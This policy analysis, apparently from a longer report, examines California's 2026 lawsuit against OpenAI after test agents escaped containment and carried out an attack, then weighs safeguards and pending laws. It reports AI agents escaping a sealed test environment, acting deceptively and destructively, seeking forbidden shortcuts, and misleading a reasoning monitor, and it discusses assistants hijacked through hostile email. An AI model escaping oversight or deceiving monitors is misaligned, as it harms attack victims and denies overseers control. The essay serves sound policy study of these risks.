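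On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under laws that do not require him to prove that OpenAI wanted the attack or establish why the agents carried it out. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on a ban on unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that many people share. The case depends on whether the company tested dangerous models without enough protection and misled the public about its precautions.

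Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks. A court has yet to rule on these allegations, though OpenAI's August account supports some of them.

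The complaint doesn't deny that the models were misaligned, and it describes them as unpredictable and prone to "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" in pursuit of their tasks. That behaviour is part of the case for negligence, in the everyday sense of the word. Responsibility for negligence depends on what precautions people took and what they knew about the danger, not on why the models behaved as they did.

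OpenAI explained the problem differently. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out the company over "misaligned model activity", a challenge he said every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The two explanations are compatible, but each helps the side that offers it, because misalignment is a problem for the whole industry, while a badly sealed test environment is the fault of whoever built it.

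Journalists still used "rogue", the word Bonta had rejected. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) at least put it in quotation marks, but Bonk's Engadget article, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), did not. The headline of Bonta's own announcement, the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), refers to "cybersecurity incidents", which is accurate but could equally describe an attack on OpenAI by outsiders.

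Another official account is less accurate. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General wrote that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but the company had been testing it internally. The error matters because it implies that the public could have protected itself by avoiding the model, which nobody outside OpenAI could have done.

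The suit asks for court orders, repayment of any improper gains and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The complaint reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua notes that it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would be:

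80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, and reach a much larger sum. But under the count used here, the money would matter little to OpenAI, and far less than the court orders. A judge could fairly easily order a company to isolate its tests and monitor its agents. Ordering the company to train a model with no tendency to cheat would be much harder, because nobody can reliably check whether the training worked.

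### Which safeguards fit which causes

After the incident, OpenAI wrote that it needed to strengthen its models' alignment, its cyber protections during tests and its monitoring. These measures guard against different problems. The table shows which causes of an AI incident each of the main safeguards addresses. The entries are judgements based on how each safeguard works, not measurements.

| Safeguard | Hijacking | Misuse | Misalignment | Containment failure | Serves several causes |
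|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting what an agent can reach | Main repair | Limits damage | Limits damage | Main repair | Yes |
| Patching software and replacing stolen credentials | Closes some routes | Protects victims | Protects victims | Main repair if a software flaw let the agent out | Yes |
| Checking and suspending users | Little help | Main repair | No help | No help | No |
| Alignment training and testing | Some help, if the model learns to distrust outside text | Some help, if the model learns to refuse | Main repair | No help | Partly |
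| Sealed test environments | Little help | Little help | Limits damage during tests | Main repair | Partly |
| Monitoring | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects | Yes |
| A shutdown switch | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Yes, once someone notices |

Checks on users are the most specialised safeguard. A company can suspend a customer who tells its AI assistant to commit a crime, but someone who hijacks the assistant through an email doesn't need an account with the company.

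Limits on access and monitoring are both useful against every cause. Access limits can be tightest only where people know in advance what an agent will need. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by that reasoning, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 case showed.

The Kill Switch Act would mandate the last safeguard in the table. A kill switch works whatever caused the problem, but on its own it would have made little difference at OpenAI, which noticed the attack too late. It would also be a crude response to a hijacking, because if a stranger took over one company's assistant, shutting down the model would cut off every other customer who used it. The bill allows for this by listing milder steps, such as disabling a single capability or suspending one account, and by requiring orders to be proportionate. Officials would still need some idea of the cause to choose the right step.

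### Whether the confusion distorts policy

One argument for not worrying much about the confusion is that safeguards against hijacking and misalignment overlap. A legislator who wrongly thinks that a hijacked assistant chose to leak files might demand tighter permissions and better monitoring, which also defend well against hijacking. A mistaken story can even help if it wins support for a useful measure that Congress had neglected. The Kill Switch Act's supporters say that no federal law requires the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and such a requirement would be valuable whatever people believed about the incident that led to it.

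This argument is strongest for broad safeguards and for the first few days after an incident. It is weaker when a law has to define what it covers. The Kill Switch Act shows how a bill can gain support from a dramatic incident that it would probably not cover. Its supporters may sincerely believe it would close the gap the incident exposed, and if it passed, Congress might see less reason to return to the subject.

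The thresholds in these laws are another problem. An assistant that leaks one company's contracts after reading a hostile email causes no deaths and far less than $100 million in damage. Hijackings of that size could happen often without triggering a report under SB 53, and would probably not count as high-stakes under the Kill Switch Act. Legislators can defend the thresholds because officials can't examine every small leak, but regulators will collect little information about the most common ways attackers exploit AI if the laws are designed around catastrophes.

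Critics also fear that stories about rogue machines draw money and attention away from ordinary security. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. Its statement was about misuse, in which people use AI to attack others, and the remedies are familiar, such as installing updates and protecting passwords. A government that responded to those attacks by funding only alignment research would leave most of the victims exposed. But the statement gives no reason to think that updates and passwords would stop a capable model from choosing harmful methods. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, for which no update existed.

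It is hard to tell whether this diversion is happening. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the AI Incident Reporting Act funds alignment research or ordinary security. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's August list of bills, includes measures against AI robocalls, unauthorised copies of people's voices and faces, and sexually explicit forgeries. The Senate passed the last of these in January. All three address people misusing AI, so Congress has not been thinking only about machines that act on their own. But a list of bills does not measure priorities, because members introduce many bills that never advance. A better test would be to sort bills, hearings and budgets by the cause they address, then compare the months before and after July 2026.

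The opposite mistake, treating misalignment as a security problem, gets less attention. Officials who make it may accept a patch as the solution. OpenAI could build a perfectly sealed test environment, satisfy a court and still sell a model that had learned to look for forbidden shortcuts. Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents pointed towards a similarly incomplete fix.

Mistaking misalignment for hijacking is probably the more dangerous error for the most capable models, because a patch can end an investigation before anybody examines the model. For an ordinary business that uses an AI assistant, the reverse mistake is likely more dangerous, since a manager waiting for developers to solve alignment may not restrict what the assistant can do when it reads a stranger's email. A law could guard against both mistakes by requiring a company to report the cause it suspects, the evidence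 for it and the causes it has not ruled out, and to update the report as it learns more. The EU code comes closest to requiring this, while SB 53 lets a company describe what its AI did without explaining why.
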